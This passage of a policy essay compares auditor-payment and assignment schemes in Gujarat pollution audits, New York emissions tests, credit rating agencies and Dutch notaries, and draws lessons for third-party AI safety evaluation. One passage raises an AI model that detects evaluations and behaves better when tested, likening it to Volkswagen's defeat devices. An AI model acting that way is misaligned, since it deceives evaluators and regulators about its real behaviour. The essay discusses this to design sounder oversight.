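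The audit reform was cheap, adding about $400 per plant per year for proper auditing and $180 for back-checks, according to the report to the funder. The published paper estimates a benefit of $7,300 per plant from lower pollution, against total costs of about $1,300. Duflo and colleagues call these figures far from definitive, partly because they had no good estimate of the damage pollution does in Gujarat.

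### What the experiment could not separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of changing the payer. The fee also nearly doubled when the payer changed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, but they found some indirect evidence on two of the changes.

One is the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution in the new system drifted down during the first year, probably because plants were cleaning up. It jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, and the other plants showed no similar jump. This suggests that auditors became more truthful, if nothing else changed at the same time. But the working paper also shows that the share of readings reported as compliant rose in the second year, after allowing for trends. The researchers thought their method handled this yes-or-no measure poorly.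 They may be right, but the evidence for the bonus is weaker than the jump alone suggests.

Back-checks may also improve reporting while plants still choose and pay their auditors. In the last season, auditors under the old system reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of their client plants, though Duflo and colleagues describe this finding as tentative. If it holds, back-checks could do some good in AI before anyone agrees on a new payer.

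The data don't separate the effects of random assignment or the central pool from those of the other changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. With only a higher fee, auditors could keep the extra money without doing more work. With only back-checks, auditors hoping to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment supports the combination much more strongly than any single part.

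### What Gujarat adopted

Gujarat implemented only part of the reform. The regulator's leadership approved it in 2012, but a court had ordered the original audit scheme and did not approve the change until 2015. The regulator then began assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that helped to fund the study, found that on-site back-checks had still not started by 2019 and that officials were scrutinising the audit reports instead.

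A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. None of the officials explained why back-checks were left out. 3ie suspects the reason was a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page from J-PAL, the research network to which the study's authors belong, describes the reform as a scale-up based on the experiment. That seems generous because, although random assignment lowers N, the reward for a lenient reputation, q could fall back towards zero without back-checks, and a plant could still secretly pay its assigned auditor. 3ie gives no figures on whether audit reports became more accurate after 2015.

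Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but had not changed their rules by 2019. Neither had a system of outside auditors to reform. Gujarat, which had the auditors, a court order and a regulator who knew the system was failing, still took years to adopt part of the package.

### Vehicle tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but drivers choose the garage. This market therefore shows what can happen when the fee is fixed but the client still chooses the inspector.

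In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests that 11,423 garages and other licensed sites carried out from 2007 to 2010. A garage can earn far more from repairs and servicing than from the test. For a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, this work cost over $2,200 a year. Drivers were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car.

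Bennett and colleagues had no back-checks, so they tested whether garages with more rivals within 0.2 miles passed a larger share of cars, after allowing for each car's mileage, age, make and model, and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this is roughly one extra pass for every 80 failures. The first rival had a considerably larger effect than later ones.

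Two comparisons suggest that garages in busy areas were more lenient because they competed for customers, rather than because of other differences, such as having more chances to learn tricks from one another. Sites that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a utility's vans, have no customers to lose, and having more garages nearby did not make them more lenient. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

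A difference in the test rules points more directly to cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that recover only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these indicators unset, but newer cars were allowed only one, so faults were harder to hide this way on newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

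Garages in their first year of testing responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Most new garages closed within two years, and with the price fixed they could not attract drivers with a discount. The state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 for cheating in 2010, but this was evidently not enough to remove the effect of competition.

Competition does not increase misconduct in every market. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study of companies in general, in which competition reduced misconduct and firms that misbehaved later lost ground if they had strong competitors. The likely difference is that customers often dislike misconduct, whereas a driver with a polluting car benefits from an inspector's misconduct and other people breathe the fumes. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that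 markets with many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising. But an AI developer choosing a verifier is in much the same position as the driver, because a lenient verdict helps the developer and other people bear the risk.

### Applying the results to AI

The law required inspections in both Gujarat and New York. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to file an audit, yet about 30% of plants filed none in a typical year of the experiment. A frontier developer that can turn away evaluators can also turn away a randomly chosen one, so random assignment would need a legal duty behind it, or at least a commitment that the developer could not easily withdraw.

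Back-checks are harder to arrange for AI. A second inspector in Gujarat could put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare the result with a numerical limit. An AI developer may have updated its model by the time a second evaluator arrives, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. Repeating a test also fails to expose a product that detects the test and behaves differently. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that could detect when a car was probably being tested in a laboratory and change how it ran. Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same false reassurance, as would repeating an evaluation of an AI model that behaved better whenever it detected one.

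If an evidence custodian kept the test settings, the full transcripts, and the exact model version or secure access to it, a second evaluator could rerun some tests and score the transcripts again. Judgments about whether a company's safeguards are adequate are harder to check this way, because two careful, honest experts may disagree. A bonus for matching the second opinion could therefore lead evaluators to guess the consensus.

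The small number of developers is another difficulty. If four developers each had one assessment a year and a regulator back-checked 20% of the assessments, it would check fewer than one a year on average. It would do better to repeat some of the tests in every assessment, for example a fifth of them. The Gujarat researchers did something similar, sampling individual readings instead of whole plants.

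Gujarat also had more inspectors to draw on. At least 34 audit firms were active in each year, more firms wanted to join the experiment than it could use, and the engineering colleges supplied separate back-checkers. AI safety evaluation has only a few hundred specialists, who often know one another, so an independent second team would be harder to find. A regulator might also hesitate to strike off a bad evaluator if there were only two or three others, which would make L smaller.

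Random assignment should cope better with a small pool of evaluators, because it removes the client's choice even if there are only three. Changing evaluators every year would waste the time they spend learning a company's systems. Financial auditors have the same difficulty, and in the working paper Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for perhaps five years and removing them early if their work is grossly inadequate.

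The New York results are a reason for caution about creating a market of competing AI verifiers while developers still choose among them. The first rival had the largest effect there, and new garages responded most strongly to competition. Developers are also much larger clients than drivers, so losing one would hurt a verifier far more. If someone other than the developers assigned the work, having more verifiers would help, since some could back-check the others.

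## Credit rating agencies: payment by the issuer

Credit rating agencies first sold their ratings to the investors who relied on them and later charged the companies being rated, while the ratings themselves stayed much the same. A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to default on a debt and how much lenders would recover if it did. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to D, for borrowers already in default. Most grades are divided into finer steps called notches, so A- is one notch below A.

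The most important line on the scale lies between BBB- and BB+. Bonds above it are called "investment grade" and bonds below it "junk". Many pension funds and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and banks and insurers have to hold more capital against lower-rated ones (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). The relying parties therefore include regulators as well as investors. A borrower just below the line can gain a lot from a rating one notch higher.

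### From subscribers to issuers

The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors by subscription. Moody's began charging issuers, the organisations that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Becker and Milbourn quote the economist Lawrence White, who noticed that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. A subscriber could copy a rating book for friends at almost no cost. An agency could stop this only by enforcing its contracts, and it might never find the people who had broken them.

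Copying is probably not the whole explanation, because issuers also had to be willing to pay. In 1970 the railway company Penn Central defaulted on its short-term debt, and other borrowers then had to reassure lenders. From 1975 the SEC's rules also relied on ratings from agencies it recognised, which made those ratings more valuable to issuers.

Once issuers paid for ratings, copying helped the business instead of hurting it, because an issuer wants as many investors as possible to see a good rating. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (0.0425%) of the value of most bond issues, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, rating a $500 million bond would cost its issuer $212,500. S&P gave discounts to frequent issuers, which were also the customers it had the most to lose by displeasing.

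### What happened when S&P changed payer

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and many bonds had a rating from both. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this overlap to test whether the source of payment affects ratings. For corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, it compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bond, before and after S&P began charging issuers in July 1974. An improving economy alone should have raised both agencies' ratings.

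Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose to match. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 10 basis points. That saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The first year's saving of 10 basis points was more than the top fee of 4.25 basis points on S&P's later price list, though the comparison is imperfect because the list comes from another era.

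S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or because it had weaker credit and needed a good rating more. This makes an unrelated change at S&P in 1974 a less likely explanation, but it does not prove that the higher ratings were wrong.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and reaches a conclusion more favorable to issuer payment. An issuer that pays an agency also has a contract with it and may share nonpublic information. In this study, more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. Those agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting default than investor-paid ones. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose partly because it had learned good news about the issuers.

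Issuer payment could have both inflated ratings and given agencies better information. An issuer with weak credit has the most reason to press for a generous rating, but also the most reason to volunteer favourable facts it hasn't disclosed. The default results are stronger evidence than the rise in ratings because they compare the agencies' opinions with what happened later. They suggest that issuer payment in the 1970s brought agencies real information, alongside any inflation of ratings. AI developers can also offer evaluators private information, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators do see things that outsiders can't. A payment reform that took away this access might make evaluators' findings less biased but also less accurate.

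### Structured products before 2008

The damage was much worse in structured products, which banks build by pooling loans or bonds and selling claims on the pool. In a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), the bank divides these claims into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses and the top tranche the last, so the top tranche can get an AAA rating even if many of the underlying loans are risky. The bank wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because it is the easiest to sell. Its maximum size depends on the agency's estimate of how many loans will default together.

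*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examines 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. The agency frequently allowed a larger AAA tranche than its computer model supported. These adjustments grew over time and were largest for the CDOs that did worst in the model. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA, the next grade down.

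The CDOs with large adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades than the others. Analysts are entitled to overrule a model, but if they had made these adjustments because the model missed some strength, the CDOs should have held up at least as well as the rest. Griffin and Tang also could not explain the adjustments by the other factors they thought likely to matter.

A second comparison comes closer to isolating the incentive. The agency had one department that rated new CDOs and another that monitored them afterwards. Only the first helped to win new business. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) found that the ratings department used more favourable assumptions than the monitoring department did for the same products. If the ratings department had followed the monitoring department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have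 had at least one AAA tranche that failed the main test for that rating. The CDOs rated on more favourable assumptions were again more likely to be downgraded. This resembles the finding in Gujarat that the same audit firm reported differently under different incentives, although this comparison was not randomised.

Credit ratings can rank products correctly and still be too high. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, defends issuer payment partly by pointing out that even in the crisis, mortgage securities and CDOs with higher ratings defaulted less often than those with lower ones. That is true, but the ranking would be the same if an agency raised every rating by three notches, and an insurer that relied on AAA ratings to set its reserves would then hold too little capital. An AI evaluator could likewise rank models correctly while wrongly calling all of them safe.

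### How shopping creates bias among honest agencies

An issuer can also get a flattering rating through rating shopping, even if no agency biases its opinion. The issuer asks several agencies for provisional ratings, hires the agency that gives the highest rating and leaves the others' ratings unpublished.

Suppose a bond has a true default risk of 4%, and its issuer consults three honest agencies. Each is equally likely to estimate the risk at 3%, 4% or 5%, whatever the others find. An investor who saw one of these estimates, chosen at random, would get the right figure on average.

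The issuer, however, publishes the lowest. There are 27 equally likely combinations of answers. At least one agency arrives at 3% in 19 of them, so the issuer publishes 3%. In seven combinations the lowest answer is 4%. The issuer has to publish 5% only in the single case where all three agencies arrive at 5%. The average published estimate is therefore

(19 × 3% + 7 × 4% + 1 × 5%) ÷ 27 = 3.33%

The bond now looks about a sixth safer than it is, even though no agency has done anything wrong. The bias grows as the issuer consults more agencies.

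| Agencies consulted | Chance that the published estimate is too low | Average published estimate (true risk 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4.00% |
| 2 | 56% | 3.56% |
| 3 | 70% | 3.33% |
| 5 | 87% | 3.14% |

An issuer gains from shopping for ratings only when agencies disagree, so it would gain nothing if every agency could measure the risk exactly. Becker and Milbourn describe a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which more complex products lead to more shopping and more bias. This fits the difference between ordinary bonds and CDOs. In a model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, agencies inflate their ratings more when more investors take them at face value.

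An investor sees one rating and cannot tell whether the issuer obtained others. An investor who knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies could correct for the bias, at least on average. A record of every rating request would provide this information, which the agency that issued the published rating could not supply by doing more careful work.

Rules on how to combine ratings also matter. Until July 2005, the investment bank Lehman Brothers sorted bonds in its widely used index by the lower of their Moody's and S&P ratings, so a favourable third opinion could not help a bond that only one of the two rated investment grade. Lehman then began to count Fitch Ratings, the third-largest agency, and to use the middle rating of the three, so a good rating from Fitch could raise such a bond to investment grade. In the invented example, making the issuer publish two of its three estimates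 would bring their average to 3.67% and halve the bias. Making it publish all three would remove the bias.

Ratings shopping matters less for ordinary US corporate bonds because Moody's and S&P have a policy of rating nearly all those sold to the public, whether or not the issuer pays. They can do this from published accounts. A CDO issuer, however, could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the details of the asset pool.

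An AI developer is much more like the CDO issuer. It controls access to unreleased models and can commission several evaluations, and experts disagree about how to measure many of the risks. In METR's pilot, a company could drop out without readers knowing. If developers had to register each evaluation with an evidence custodian before it began, a regulator could at least count those that were never published.

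### A third agency enters

Regulators and legislators long hoped that competition would improve ratings, since Moody's and S&P dominated the market. Fitch, founded in 1913, stayed small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989 and it began to merge with rivals. In the typical industry, it issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved where Fitch had become a serious rival and where it had not.

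Ratings from the two older agencies rose as Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings rose by 14 percentage points, the average company rating rose by 0.19 notches, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a notch. After allowing for differences between individual companies, the increase was equivalent to about one company in nine moving up a notch. For individual bonds, it was only one in 17. The effect was larger for companies that relied more heavily on debt, which had more to gain from a good rating.

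The ratings also became less informative, explaining less of the difference in interest rates between bonds and predicting default less accurately. In one test, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch had a large one.

Becker and Milbourn think the reason is reputation. An agency that flatters a client risks the future profits it could make from being trusted. A new rival reduces those profits, so the agency has less to lose. In the condition for honest reporting set out earlier, competition lowers L, the loss from being caught. It may also raise r, the chance that the agency loses a client over an adverse finding, because the client can go to another agency.

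Becker and Milbourn looked for signs that Fitch had instead grown fastest in industries whose ratings were already getting worse. They found no clear link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Company accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries were not simply harder to judge. The results also held when they replaced Fitch's actual market share with one predicted from its position in 1995.

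These checks have not settled the argument. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) used the same measure of competition but accounted for unobserved differences between industries in another way, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which studied government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Becker and Milbourn cite research which found that the arrival of a second rating agency in the insurance market made ratings more informative.

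So the evidence that competition corrupts is weaker for credit ratings than for New York's garages. There is even less evidence that competition removes the conflict of interest when the party being assessed chooses its assessor. A law that licensed several AI verifiers and let developers choose among them would rely on competition to remove that conflict.

### Charging investors again

Investors could also have conflicts of interest if they paid for ratings, though they seem a natural choice to pay because they lose money when a rating is too generous. An investor who already owns a bond would like its rating to stay high, and one with a short position (a bet that the price will fall) would like a downgrade.

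The SEC raised this problem in January 2013, when it sanctioned Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors pay. Egan-Jones had told the SEC that it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions. But its staff knew some clients' holdings, and on at least three occasions the information reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (Tang, Peytcheva and Li, 2018) describes the case and tests whether an agency's knowledge of its clients' holdings can change a rating.

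In one experiment, graduate business students acted as analysts and rated two companies, one safer and one riskier, using output from a rating model. They gave higher ratings when they learned that an important client owned the company's debt or shares, and lower ones when the client was betting against it. The bias appeared for both companies, but it was smaller when the students believed that the company's other investors were sophisticated and likely to scrutinise the rating. The experiment shows that investor payment leaves a conflict of interest in place, although students are not professional analysts and the results can't show how often this happens in practice. The pressure should be less uniform than under issuer payment, because subscribers want ratings to move in different directions, while issuers all want them to go up.

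Free riding may be a bigger problem than bias. Besides photocopying ratings, investors can avoid paying for them by watching bond prices. In Veldkamp and Kurlat's (2011) model, investors who buy a rating trade on it, which moves the bond's price and lets other investors learn much of what the rating contained. Each investor therefore has a reason to let someone else pay. In the model, most investors still buy ratings when an asset has a large investor base, but when the base is small, the issuer wants to provide the rating. People who rely on AI evaluations could free-ride even more easily, since millions would benefit from a published safety finding and few would pay for it.

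One response is to make everyone who uses a rating pay, including companies that mention it in their contracts. The SEC considered such a proposal, under which outside auditors would check that users had paid. It would reduce free riding, but someone would also have to pay the auditors.

*Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, a 2016 paper by Anil Kashyap and Natalia Kovrijnykh, models investors who use a rating to decide whether to finance a firm. Nobody can observe how hard the agency worked on the rating, so its pay has to depend on the rating and on how the firm turns out. Rating errors are larger when the firm orders the rating than when investors do. Investors still tolerate more errors than would be best for society, and they order ratings too often. Society may therefore be better off under either arrangement, depending on how good people expect the firm's project to be before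 anyone rates it. The best pay scheme also makes the agency slow to admit its mistakes.

Actual ratings don't show a clear advantage for either payer. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the corporate bond ratings of investor-paid Egan-Jones with those of the three big issuer-paid agencies. Although issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and its accuracy was similar or lower. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden large downgrades, but it also reversed itself more often. Skill, access to information and reputation must account for some of these differences, so the comparison can't show what would happen if an agency changed only its payer.

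Investor-paid agencies may do more good by competing with issuer-paid agencies than by replacing them. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to cover it, and found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk and its rating changes carried more information. Coverage by a second agency may also change how a company's managers behave. Li (2025), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, found that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news after Egan-Jones started rating their firm.

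Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, so some of these improvements might have happened anyway. Still, the results fit the Gujarat evidence on back-checks. A second opinion from somebody the issuer does not pay can raise q, the chance that others will notice a soft rating, without replacing the first agency. Egan-Jones could offer one because listed companies publish accounts. An outside evaluator of AI would need similar information, such as guaranteed access to models or to a custodian's records.

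### The plan for an assignment board

After the financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that issuers keep paying for ratings but no longer choose the agency. The Senate passed his amendment in May 2010. According to *No Franken-scare for Moody's* (Barr, 2010), investors doubted that the amendment would do much financial harm to Moody's or S&P.

The full text of the proposal is in an appendix to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011). The SEC would have set up a Credit Rating Agency Board to handle ratings of structured products. Investors' representatives would hold a majority of the seats, with at least one seat each for issuers, agencies and an independent member. An issuer seeking a first rating would apply to the board, which would pick a qualified agency by lottery, rotation or some other published method. The board could not ask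 which agency the issuer preferred. An agency could decline a job if it explained why in writing.

Each year, the board would review how the products each agency rated had performed and how accurate the agency had been compared with others. Agencies with a good record could get more assignments. The issuer would pay the assigned agency a "reasonable" fee, and the agencies would pay the board's expenses.

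This design dealt directly with r, since an agency could no longer lose the next job by disappointing an issuer. Unlike random assignment in Gujarat, it also linked future work to past accuracy. But issuers could still buy additional ratings after the first, so an issuer unhappy with its assigned rating could have sought a better one and advertised that as well. The proposal required issuers to state clearly which kind of rating they were quoting, which would have helped careful investors more than careless ones.

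Senate and House negotiators dropped the board. The HuffPost opinion piece *Nothing Should Be Random About Rating Agency Assignments* welcomed the decision, arguing that the approved agencies differed alarmingly in their qualifications. The objection was serious because, although eight agencies were registered to rate asset-backed securities in 2011, the three largest had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings of structured products. A pure lottery would have sent complicated deals to firms with little experience of them, while one weighted by experience would have kept giving nearly all the work to the three agencies that had failed.

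Congress settled on a compromise in section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. The SEC had two years to study the idea. It was then to set up an assignment system by rule, as it judged necessary or appropriate, using the Senate's version unless it found a better one. The study had to cover how to set fees, how to measure accuracy, whether assignment was constitutional and whether it would create moral hazard, meaning that investors might take less care because the government seemed to stand behind the rating. The Senate's text had tried to prevent this by requiring a disclaimer on every assigned rating.

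The SEC's staff reported in December 2012, some months late. They considered three options, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick: setting up an assignment system, strengthening the existing rule on unsolicited ratings, or finding another way to pay agencies. The existing rule requires issuers of structured products to share the information they give a hired agency with other agencies, so that those agencies can publish their own ratings. The staff recommended more research, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). They also suggested a public discussion, but did not choose among the three options. The SEC held the discussion on 14 May 2013, with a panel for each option, according to its page *Credit Ratings Roundtable* (2013).

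The SEC never set up the board. No single decision ended the plan, but the statute let the SEC judge what was necessary, which made delay easy. Even a more determined regulator would have had difficulty measuring accuracy, which the board needed to do to reward accurate agencies. A structured product can take years to fail, and in a good economy even an overrated one may pay out in full. In the meantime, an agency could protect itself by copying the others, since a board that compared agencies would find it hard to punish a mistake they all made.

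In Gujarat, a college could check a measurement by repeating it within a couple of weeks. A board assigning AI verifiers would find them harder to assess than either the Gujarat auditors or credit rating agencies, because a verifier might overlook a danger that never causes an accident and so never comes to light. The board would have to judge verifiers on the quality of their work, which it could do only if somebody had kept the working papers.

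### Rotation in Europe and the rules today

The European Union tried limiting how long an issuer and an agency could stay together. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) gives some support for this approach. Companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than similar companies, but they did not default less. The ratings gap was larger among companies with more reason to manipulate what they told the agency or to put pressure on it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds. This suggests that companies learn how to influence a particular agency, although Mählmann could compare them only on characteristics he could observe.

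In 2011 the European Commission proposed compulsory rotation for most ratings that issuers pay for. The law the EU passed in 2013 requires it only for re-securitisations, which are structured products built out of other structured products. An agency may rate new re-securitisations based on the same originator's assets for at most four years. It must then wait as long as the contract lasted, up to another four years, before doing so again. Small agencies are exempt. Few banks were still selling re-securitisations by then, so the rule has produced little evidence on whether rotation works.

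The same law requires issuers of structured products to hire at least two agencies. Two published ratings leave less room for shopping than one, as the invented example shows. But the issuer still picks both agencies and can avoid any it expects to be strict.

Issuer payment has outlasted all these efforts. The American Action Forum, a think tank, noted that about a decade after the crisis the SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, was still asking whether other payment models would align agencies better with investors. Regulators in the United States and Europe now license and inspect the agencies, but issuers still choose and pay the three that dominate the market.

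Regulators have been firmer about records. In September 2024 the SEC fined six agencies, including Moody's, S&P and Fitch, a total of more than $49 million for failing to preserve staff messages about their rating work. Investigators of the 2008 crisis had used internal emails and messages to learn how analysts talked about pressure from issuers. A custodian that keeps records of AI developers should therefore also keep their verifiers' correspondence, since a published finding won't show who asked for changes.

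## Notaries: fixed fees, limited entry and personal liability

Most countries with civil-law notaries set or cap the notaries' fees, whereas governments left the price of a credit rating to the agencies and their clients. A civil-law notary is a trained lawyer who holds a public office and runs it as a private business. Such notaries practise in most of continental Europe and Latin America. In the Netherlands, people must use a notary to transfer a house, take out a mortgage or set up a limited company. They choose and pay the notary, who must still look after every party impartially and consider the interests of outsiders, such as the tax authority.

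A notary is both a verifier and an evidence custodian. The notary checks that the parties understand and intend what they are signing, and warns anyone who may be at a disadvantage. The notary then draws up the deed, keeps the original and issues copies. A Dutch court must accept what the deed records unless someone proves it wrong, and a creditor can enforce the deed without first winning a lawsuit.

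### The safeguards

Before 1999, the KNB, the professional body for Dutch notaries, fixed their fees and treated discounts as misconduct. The fee for a house sale was a percentage of the price. A client could not bargain the fee down or offer a higher one for a favourable deed.

The Crown also limited the number of notaries in each district, partly according to how much the existing ones earned. A qualified candidate often waited ten years for a vacancy. The limit left a disappointed client with fewer other notaries to try.

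Notaries are personally liable for faulty work, but Nahuis and Noailly (2005), in *Competition and Quality in the Notary Profession*, doubt that this is enough. Most clients never find out whether their notary's advice was good, and faulty advice is hard to prove. Liability also offers little protection if the notary has gone bankrupt or run off with the money. Reputation protects outsiders, people who aren't the notary's clients, even less, because future clients have no reason to avoid a notary who neglected somebody else's interests. The people who rely on an AI custodian's records would often be such outsiders.

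Disciplinary bodies can punish notaries or remove them from office. A Dutch government committee led by the judge A. Hammerstein, the Commissie Evaluatie Wet op het notarisambt, examined how well this worked and published its report, *Het beste van twee werelden*, in 2005. Each district's disciplinary chamber included notaries, who could read the files on close colleagues. The chambers depended on complaints, but notaries rarely reported one another. Many notaries also thought the punishments were too mild. The committee proposed separating supervision from discipline and having five regional chambers, each with two judges and one notary.

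### How a protected income might keep notaries honest

Fixed fees and limited entry raise notaries' incomes, so notaries have more to lose by abusing their office, which raises L in the condition for honest reporting. Suppose the office is worth €1.5 million more over the rest of a notary's career than the next-best job. Taking a €30,000 bribe then loses money on average if the chance of being caught and removed is above 2%. If competition cuts that €1.5 million difference to €150,000, the chance has to be above 20%. The same arithmetic applies to a notary who could save €30,000 by skipping checks.

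A protected income does less to keep a notary honest when a client is large, because higher fees also make that client more valuable. If a property developer provides 40% of the notary's extra income and would leave over an honest deed, the chance of removal for a dishonest one must exceed 40% to deter the notary, however high the fees are. For a verifier with four equally profitable AI developers as clients, the threshold would be 25%, and with a single client it would be 100%. High fees would therefore protect the independence of AI verifiers less well than that of a notary with hundreds of small clients.

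One objection is that clients pay for the protection whether or not it works. Dutch house prices more than doubled in the decade to 2004, and under a percentage scale notaries' fees would have risen with them, although the work was much the same. Critics in the 1990s complained that the fees were unrelated to costs and that notaries were making high profits. The KNB answered that letting notaries set their own fees would force them to please their clients. It also pointed to Quebec, where fees fell and claims against notaries rose, both sharply, after liberalisation. The KNB had an interest in the outcome, but its prediction was specific enough to test.

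### What the Dutch reform changed

The Notary Act of 1999 deregulated fees for family and company work immediately and fees for property work in stages until July 2003. It abolished the limits on the number of notaries, although that number could not grow by more than 10% a year until 2003. New notaries could open an office where they liked if a committee approved their business plan. The act kept the notaries' legal monopoly and the requirement for a university degree, and it doubled the required traineeship to six years.

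Fees moved in both directions, as the Hammerstein committee's figures show.

| Service | Change in average fee, 1999–2004 |
|---|---|
| Will | +97% |
| Marriage contract with wills | +60% |
| Cohabitation agreement | +39% |
| Transfer and mortgage, house worth €113,500 | +10% |
| Transfer, house worth €245,000 | −10% |
| Transfer and mortgage, house worth €363,000 | −17% |
| Transfer and mortgage, house worth €590,000 | −36% |

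Under the old scale, notaries used profits from house sales to keep wills cheap. Letting notaries set their own fees largely ended this subsidy, so buyers of expensive houses gained most. Changes in inheritance law also made family deeds more complicated, which explains part of the increase in their price. Verstappen, a law professor quoted by the Dutch legal news site Advocatie, says wills have become too expensive for many people. But the number of registered wills rose from 234,700 in 1999 to 325,500 in 2003, so higher fees did not reduce overall demand at first. *Competition in professional services markets* (2006) concludes from the Dutch case, and from the end of solicitors' monopoly on property transfers in England and Wales, that deregulation does not guarantee lower prices.

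Few new competitors appeared. The number of independent offices had been steady at 740 to 750 and had risen to only 768 by August 2004. Most new notaries joined existing offices.

Nahuis and Noailly, economists at the Dutch government's policy bureau, the CPB, measured competition in two ways. They compared the profits of low-cost and high-cost offices, because stronger competition should reward efficiency more. They also compared how large a town had to be to support one office and to support two. If a second office forces profits down, a town must be much larger to support both. The ratio of the two town sizes was 2.55 in 1995 and 2.61 in 2003, a difference that could be due to chance. By both measures, competition for ordinary local clients was no stronger after the reform than in the mid-1990s. Some evidence suggested that competition had increased for business clients, who shop nationally.

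### Mistakes in the deeds

Nahuis and Noailly measured quality by counting how often the land registry asked notaries to correct a deed. Clients don't see these corrections, so they may reveal carelessness that a client would miss. The sample was the same 734 notaries in 1995 and 2003, some in towns with one office and some in towns with several.

In 1995, notaries with local rivals had 14% fewer corrections than those without, after adjusting for the number of deeds. In 2003, they had 9% more. Adjusting for differences between towns, such as population and income, reduced the 2003 gap to 4%, which could be due to chance. The change between the two years was still statistically significant.

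The difference in corrections was small. The average notary had 2.8 corrections on 261 deeds in 2003, so a 9% difference is about one extra correction per thousand deeds, and some corrections were for typing errors. Clients noticed almost no difference, rating their notaries at about four out of five in a 2002 survey whether or not the town had a rival office.

It is also unclear whether competition caused the change. CPB (2006), a note to the Dutch parliament, points out that competition had hardly increased, so something else may have led to the extra mistakes. In Nahuis and Noailly's own figures, corrections did not rise in the same way for notaries whose towns went from one office to several between 1995 and 2003, although this estimate is imprecise.

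The Hammerstein committee had the research firm EIM run a different test. EIM compared offices known for very low prices with others in regions where notaries competed hardest on fees. Nationally, about 1.5% of deeds needed a correction, and the rate at the cheap offices was no higher than at their neighbours. The cheap offices also checked the property register about as often as a careful notary should. They kept prices down with fewer, younger staff and more automation, and their owners accepted lower incomes.

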